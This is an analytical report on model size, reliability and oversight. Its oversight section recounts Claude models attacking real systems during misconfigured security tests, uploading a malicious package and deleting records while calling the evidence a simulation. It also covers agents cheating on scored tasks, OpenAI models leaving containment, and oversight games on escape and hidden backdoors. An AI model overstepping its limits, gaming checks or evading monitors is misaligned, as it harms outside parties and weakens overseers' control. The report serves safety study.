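Newer hardware can fit a larger model in a single system. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips with fast links so that they work like one very large server. At 192 GB per chip, it would hold nearly 14,000 GB, enough for 8 trillion parameters at one byte each. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that running a model on this system also costs less, at $0.082 per million tokens compared with $0.59 on the older H100, at the same speed for each user.

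Storing parameters at lower precision also reduces the number of chips needed. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* describes running a later version of Kimi K2 on four B200 chips with 4-bit parameters, at about 50 tokens a second per user. The original needed 16 H200s at one byte per parameter. The drop is partly because each B200 has more memory, but the 4-bit version still uses only about a third as much memory in total.

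Better design can shrink the model itself. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters, or nearly half if you count a separate table of 196 billion parameters. The KV cache shrank even more, to 890 bytes per token, so a million-token conversation needs less than 1 GB.

Some of the burden is also temporary. SemiAnalysis found that software improvements made DeepSeek-V4 more than 100 times as fast on AMD chips 26 days after its release as it was at first. But some improvements make the system more complex. Kimi K3's jump from 118 to 370 tokens a second came from adding a small second model that predicts several tokens ahead for the large one to check. The operator has to run both models, and SGLang's standard recipes can't combine this method with pipeline parallelism.

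Distillation, which may have helped the smaller Opus models catch up, can also replace several models with one. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce their skills.

One large model can be simpler to run than a group of smaller ones. Four specialist models with 400 billion parameters each would take as much memory as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the operator would also need software to choose between them and enough spare chips for each model's busiest hour. With a single model, all users share the same chips, so extra programming requests can use capacity that mathematics requests have left free.

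## Are larger models less reliable?

A larger model needs more chips, so hardware failures interrupt it more often unless the provider pays for spares. But how often a model guesses when it doesn't know something, or cheats on a task, has little visible connection with its size and varies greatly between developers.

### More chips, more failures

Suppose each chip is unavailable 0.1% of the time, chips fail independently, and a copy of the model stops whenever any of its chips fails. A copy on n chips is then available 0.999ⁿ of the time. The first three rows use the chip counts calculated earlier for storing each parameter in one byte.

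| Chips in one copy | Example | Time available | Hours down per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 trillion parameters | 99.4% | 52 |
| 27 | 5 trillion parameters | 97.3% | 233 |
| 42 | 8 trillion parameters | 95.9% | 360 |
| 144 | DeepSeek-V3's decode unit | 86.6% | 1,175 |

The model in the last row is by far the smallest, but DeepSeek spread it over many chips to raise its output. So the risk depends on how many chips an operator links together, and the parameter count sets only the minimum number.

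Spare copies remove most of the downtime. Two copies of the 27-chip model are both down at once for about six hours a year. A large provider needs many copies to handle its traffic, so its reliability depends on how often enough of them are working. The next table shows how often at least ten copies are available.

| Spare copies | 6-chip model | 27-chip model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 76.3% |
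| One | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| Two | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

The larger model needs two spare copies to do about as well as the smaller one does with one. The complexity cost here is mostly extra hardware, since the two spares add 54 chips to the larger model's 270, while the single spare adds 6 to the smaller model's 60.

An operator can also keep spare servers and swap one in when a part fails, which is cheaper than keeping whole copies idle. The number of spares it needs depends on how long repairs take. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures while serving mixture-of-experts models, cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many of the faults need repair by the vendor. If 2% of chips failed each month and each was out for a day and a half, a chip would be unavailable 0.1% of the time, as in the example. If each repair took a week and there were no spares,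 a 27-chip copy would be available only about 88% of the time.

### Failures during training

Hardware failures are a bigger problem in training, because all the chips work in step on a single job. One faulty chip can stop thousands of others. The developers then have to replace the faulty part and restart from the last checkpoint, losing any training done since.

The best-known figures on training interruptions come from Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Even so, the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

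*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports better figures from a newer job on about 32,000 chips, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. If each server held eight chips, the job was interrupted about once every 2.6 hours. It used twice as many chips as Llama 3's training job but was interrupted only slightly more often, because the rate per server was about 40% lower. Faulty GPU computation, once the main cause of interruptions, had fallen to fourth place, partly because the operators quickly isolated malfunctioning chips.

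Good engineering has made training more reliable even as models grew. *ReviveMoE* cites a review which found that Meta spent 56% of the training time for OPT-175B dealing with failures. Llama 3 405B, a later model with more than twice as many parameters, lost under 10% of its training time.

Failures still become more frequent as clusters grow. *MCCL* (2026) gives an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, one fails about every 26 minutes. At that rate, a developer can't restart the whole job after each failure and has to keep it running on the healthy chips.

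Some faults don't stop the job. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini's training, and notes that the risk rises with the number of components. In the 32,000-chip job, operators traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and finding a cause took from several hours to several days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a count from the Chinese company ByteDance, whose monitoring system detected about 44,000 failures on 9,600 GPUs in three months, more than one in eight of which gave no explicit error signal.

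Most of these failures waste the developer's time and money but don't affect users. Silent corruption is the exception, since an undetected error could damage the finished model.

### When the software is at fault

Spare copies don't help if every copy runs the same faulty software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although the service stayed up.

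| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long prompts | 5 August to mid-September | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting corrupted the choice of tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| A bug sometimes discarded the most probable token | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | Inconsistent quality, confirmed only on Haiku 3.5 |

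The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

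Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. The company's tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A more capable model can therefore make faults in the service that runs it harder to detect.

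Model size contributed to the discarded tokens. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more, so ranking the possible next tokens means coordinating data between chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate ranking method, and a bug in the compiler (the program that turns code into instructions for the chip) made it return completely wrong results in some cases. But the bug affected Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line of models, so the problem was not limited to its largest ones. The other two faults had no clear connection with size.

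A second set of problems, in spring 2026, had even less to do with it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits sometimes made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated this on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
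- On 16 April, it told the models to keep their messages short. One test later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the instruction was gone by 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. The forgetting bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. After fixing the bug, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not, so better models may also help providers avoid such failures.

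Model size may matter indirectly. All three changes were attempts to make responses faster or less wordy, and a provider has more reason to make such changes when its model is slow and expensive to run.

### Why the same request can get different answers

A service without bugs can still answer the same request differently from one hour to the next. One reason is that the software normally picks each token at random from the more probable ones. But answers can vary even if the operator sets the software to always take the most probable token, because of the way chips round numbers.

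A chip that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result back to 100. Adding another 0.4 would again leave 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 101 after rounding. The order of the additions changes the answer. Real chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem.

Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the best way to divide up the arithmetic depends on the batch's size. A request that arrives at a busy time may therefore have its numbers added in a different order. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token, so the same request can produce very different answers. If such a switch happened once in every 10,000 tokens, it would change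 about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 86% of 20,000-token ones.

Splitting a model across more chips creates more partial results to add up, but a model on one chip has the same problem. This kind of variation doesn't make answers worse on average, because the model scored the two tokens nearly equally. The bug that discarded tokens also appeared only at certain batch sizes, but it did make answers worse because it dropped the model's highest-scoring token.

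### Do larger models guess more?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version of the test, which has 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics. The model has no search tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

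guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a guessing rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise declined or was partly right. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers were wrong.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives that rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.2, from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for the current version of the test. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the firm's rounded scores.

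| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The two Claude models offer the closest comparison of sizes here, since Fable is the larger line. Fable 5.2 was slightly more likely to guess when it didn't have the right answer, but it answered so many more questions correctly that it gave fewer wrong answers overall. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible would choose it over either Gemini model, while Gemini 4 Argon would suit someone who most needs to avoid wrong ones.

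Capability doesn't explain the differences in guessing. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on the firm's general index of ability, but one guessed 4% of the time and the other 50%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed 55% of the time, close to the 59% of the stronger model in its family. Very small models can also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, guessed 8% of the time, although a model can easily achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question.

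Open-weight models allow a more direct test of size. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. Larger Qwen 3 models were generally better at declining to answer, up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version was much worse. The largest Llama 3 model tested, with 70 billion parameters, was also much worse than smaller ones. Extra training in a specialist field could make models answer these questions less often, as with a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, or more often, as with specialised versions of Mistral.

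Training is the more likely cause. Jackson and colleagues cite the argument that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give no credit for admitting ignorance. If wrong answers aren't penalized, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Training a model to do well on such tests will tend to make it guess, whatever its size.

Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis later reported a rate of 50% for the same model. Two figures that far apart must be measuring different things, so we shouldn't compare rates from different tests.

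### Do larger models cheat more?

A model working as an agent can also appear to finish a task without properly doing it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often this happens in 25 ordinary work scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists what counts as cheating, including tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

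| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last two rows and the Claude results come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. Fable 5.2 and the smaller Opus 5.5 cheated at the same rate, and OpenAI's two models are almost level despite a fourfold difference in price. Models from the same company tend to have similar rates, with Google's the clear exception. A gap in ability seems unlikely to explain why Gemini 4 Neon cheated about seven times as often as GPT-6.2 Sol. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, which could suggest that more capable models cheat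 less, perhaps because they can do the work honestly.

AISI got quite different rates in its security tests, where cheating meant breaking the rules or going outside the task to reach the goal. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. OpenAI's models became much better at security across those three releases, but the differences between their cheating rates could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's view that training techniques substantially shape this behaviour, "and not just raw capability", which suggests capability may also have some effect.

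Models that guess more don't necessarily cheat more either. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests but one of the highest guessing rates among leading models, so a buyer can't judge how trustworthy a model is from a single score.

### Which problems come from size?

Hardware failure is the only reliability problem that follows directly from a model's size, and a provider with enough money can hide most of it from users. Splitting a model across many chips also creates more chances for software faults, but Anthropic's worst faults came from routing, settings and product changes that could have affected a model of any size. Guessing and cheating seem to depend mainly on training, but outsiders can't rule out a modest effect of size because developers keep the sizes of most leading models secret.

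For many users, the extra ability matters more than the extra failures. Suppose Opus 4.6 ran on the 6 chips in the first example and Mythos Preview on the 27, with no spares. Opus 4.6 solved 53.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks and Mythos Preview solved 77.8%. After allowing for the larger model's downtime, someone who sent such tasks at random times would get a working fix about 53% of the time from Opus 4.6 and about 76% from Mythos Preview.

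## Do larger models make oversight harder?

Larger models cost more to test, but size explains little of why frontier models have become harder to oversee. Most of the difficulty comes from what the models can do and how long they work without a person checking on them. One early result from Anthropic suggests that larger models behave slightly better than smaller ones after similar later training.

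### Size, capability and autonomy

Size, capability and autonomy tend to grow together, so people can easily blame size for problems that capability or autonomy causes. An oversight problem comes from size if it would still arise in a model that was larger but no better. It comes from capability if it depends on the model's skills, and from autonomy if it depends on how much the model does between human checks.

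Claude Opus 5.5 is smaller than Fable 5 but more capable. It is cheaper to run on a test, but it needs tests at least as hard as Fable 5's.

Some laws still use training compute to decide which models need the closest oversight. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. If he is right, a law based only on training compute could miss some of the most capable models.

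### What tests cost and what they miss

Better models need harder tests, which take more skilled labour to build. If three experts each do a task to establish how long it takes, the tester pays for three hours of work on a one-hour task and three working weeks on a 40-hour task. Scoring can also cost more, because a program can check a short piece of code but an expert may have to judge a week of research. A shortage of long tasks limited METR's measurement of Mythos Preview. That problem came from the model's capability, so a small model with the same skills would have caused it too.

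Size mainly raises the cost of running a test. At the average costs reported for ExploitBench, the 123 attempts in the main version cost about $25,000 with Mythos Preview and $3,700 with Opus 4.7. Not all of that difference comes from size, since prices also depend on other things and a more capable model may work longer.

The length of each run matters most when testers are looking for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That takes 50 hours of running time if each run lasts a minute, but 30,000 hours if each lasts ten hours because the model is working autonomously.

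A test can also miss a threshold because it doesn't measure one narrow skill. As in the earlier example of a 50-step exploit, fixing one weak step can greatly increase a model's success rate on the whole task while barely changing its average accuracy. Testing each step separately gives more warning, but only if the testers know which steps matter.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. The Firefox result supports his doubt, because no one could have predicted from Opus 4.6's partial successes that the change would come with the next model. Pachocki similarly worries about the abilities he expects at lower loss. He does not know what they will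 be, and says developers may not be testing for them today.

### Models that entered real systems

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models entered real computer systems during tests. In each case, the model was attempting a security exercise that an outside company had built. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added the fourth in a later assessment.

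| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
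| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated outside parties | Investigated, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment (behaviour that a model's developers did not want). The models had regularly called the real internet a simulation, and the company thought they believed it. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

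The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real, so the earlier work seems to have affected how the model interpreted the evidence.

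Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, no attempt to hide evidence, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

These incidents are mainly evidence about autonomy. Each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, with no person stepping in between the model's actions. The models also needed considerable skill to do any damage, so capability contributed. But size is a poor explanation. When Anthropic recreated one kind of misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Mythos 5.1 is the direct successor of Mythos 5 and there is no sign that it is smaller. (The newer models acted only after writing that their environment was a simulation, which was true this time, so even the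 30% is hard to interpret.)

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and showed some signs of being simulated and others of being real. Anthropic has now added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

Finding the incidents afterwards was also a large job. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per transcript, one person would have needed nearly 400 working years to read the flagged ones.

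A correct configuration would not have prevented every problem of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate security test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Containment at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warned that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as the models become more capable. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes one of the new rules, under which a process that triggers a security alert must stop if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

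After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says that equally rigorous safety cases are difficult for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

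OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the system in place by 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by outsiders, and OpenAI must review a model before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training now has no live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

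The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. If the 30-minute rule still applies, an uncertain alert could leave a model running for about half an hour before anyone gives that order. This would still be far shorter than the runs in Anthropic's incidents, if an alert goes off at all.

These controls take staff time and slow down training, but how many of them a model needs depends much more on whether it could attack other systems than on how many parameters it has. Even a small model with that ability would need nearly all of them.

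### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can test only the models a company lets them use, and the strongest ones are often unreleased. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, 6.9 points above its best public model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore begun to let some evaluators work inside the companies.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR also has a separate agreement to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information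 with METR.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The right to redact can matter a lot. Because of the redactions in METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research, readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of the case, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

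Better access solves the problem of secrecy, but six people still cannot read millions of transcripts, so they have to sample them or use AI models to search them.

### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

If people cannot check everything, other AI models have to do some of the checking. Scalable oversight is research on how a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several proposed methods, including self-critique and debates between models.

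Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the overseer's chances change as the gap in capability grows. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. They then used Elo ratings, which come from chess, to turn the results into scores:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − G) / 400))

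G is the overseer's rating and M is the rating of the model it oversees. The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and 9% when the overseer's rating is 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for the two roles in every game and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat below some minimum level of ability, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model had mastered the game. A simple counting game showed this pattern.

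The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate when the model under oversight is 400 points ahead in general ability. At that gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | Overseer's job | Effect of general ability on the overseer | Effect on the other side | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Improves | Little change | 51.7% |
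| Mafia | Help find the one hidden enemy among six players | Improves faster | Improves | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden faulty behaviour in a program | Improves slowly | Improves quickly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Improves | Little change | 9.4% |

Overseers can therefore improve faster than their opponents and still usually lose, because their starting levels also matter.

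The success rates are for nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the checker for the next. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose an overseer would have a 400-point advantage over a model of equal general ability but has to oversee one that is 800 points stronger. If each point of general ability adds one point to a model's score both as overseer and as the model being overseen, the formula gives these results.

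| Number of steps | Chance at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are better than one or two, but by eight the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Even the best choice in this example fails two times out of three.

The games are much simpler than real oversight. The Wargames players only described what they would do, and a model that can write a convincing escape story might not be able to escape. The debates assume the two debaters really oppose each other. In Backdoor Code, stronger models improved mostly by producing more programs that worked, and their working attempts were no harder to detect. Even the strongest models there did not succeed much more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate probably depends on extending the trend beyond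 the models tested.

The results also rest on the assumption that the stronger model is trying to win. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents, so these percentages should not be read as failure rates for ordinary use. They are more useful as a warning about the worst case, in which a model works against its overseers. The percentages also depend on the gap in ability between the two models. If the overseer improves as quickly as the model it oversees, that gap need not grow, regardless of the models' sizes.

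### Stronger models as monitors

Better models can make oversight easier as well as harder. Anthropic could not have reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in a few weeks without Claude. Opus 4.7 found a bug in Claude Code that Opus 4.6 had missed. OpenAI uses its strongest models to continually test its containment. In all four of Engels and colleagues' games, more capable models were better overseers.

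When Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught these kinds of behaviour. Fable 5's security filters would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the automatic filters in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, though Anthropic was testing on cases it already knew about.

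Another new type of monitor works after the fact, reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. This monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's biased account of its own situation. A more skilled monitor does not help much if it makes the same mistake as the model it monitors.

Chains of thought may also become less useful for oversight as pretraining improves. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan acknowledges the problem but replies that the models used as monitors will improve too, though it is unclear whether they will keep up.

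### Should developers limit pretraining loss?

In November, Pachocki proposed that developers instead agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It summarises broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than most benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. At the rate of improvement METR estimated for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 to 0.68, the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, in about two and a half to four months.

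Comparing loss between companies would be difficult at first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, its total loss is 76. If a second model splits it into 130 tokens and predicts it equally well, its average loss is only 0.58. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove most of this problem.

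Kaplan thinks loss would be a poor basis for a limit by itself. Loss doesn't capture improvements from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. Making a finished model look worse on a capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about the results, which an auditor could detect more easily.

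Kaplan's other objection is that a limit could make models less safe. Developers who could not improve pretraining might take smaller pretrained models and give them much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores in ways nobody intended. In support, Kaplan published the scores of four models that went through later training together on automated checks for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better.

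| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is the most direct public evidence on size, and it suggests that larger models may be slightly better behaved. But the larger models were also more capable, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of capability. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to show awareness that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

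*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Kaplan's preferred alternative, in which developers would track a capability index, test directly whether models can escape monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would verify the results. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, and Pachocki had always meant to combine it with other measurements, so the two disagree less than they appear to.

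The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, examined a simple version of the proposal in which developers do not lower their loss for at least the next few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that it would be good but other ways of slowing down would be better. They agree that developers could game it. An obvious example is a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinitely bad loss but could still be very capable. Independent auditors would need to inspect training methods and data to catch subtler cases.

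Larsen and colleagues' main additional worry is that researchers would keep discovering better methods during a pause, and a company that later broke the limit, or waited for it to end, could apply them all at once. This could produce the kind of jump that is hard to anticipate with current tests. They would therefore limit research on better pretraining methods as well. They still support the simpler version because it would buy time and establish a standard that developers could improve.

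Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives a rough estimate of how much a limit would delay progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies under a limit, a year's normal progress would take about 23 months (16 to 34 months across the interval). Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to those companies. The delay would be shorter if they moved effort from pretraining into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects.

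## Is the added complexity worth it if cheaper models catch up?

In security, the best open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match the strongest closed ones. A larger model is worth its extra cost if someone can do enough with it before open-weight models catch up, or if the cheaper model fails so often that using it costs much more than its price suggests. Security defenders often meet one of these conditions, but many ordinary users meet neither.

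### How long does a lead last?

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in security. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of models from 2025.

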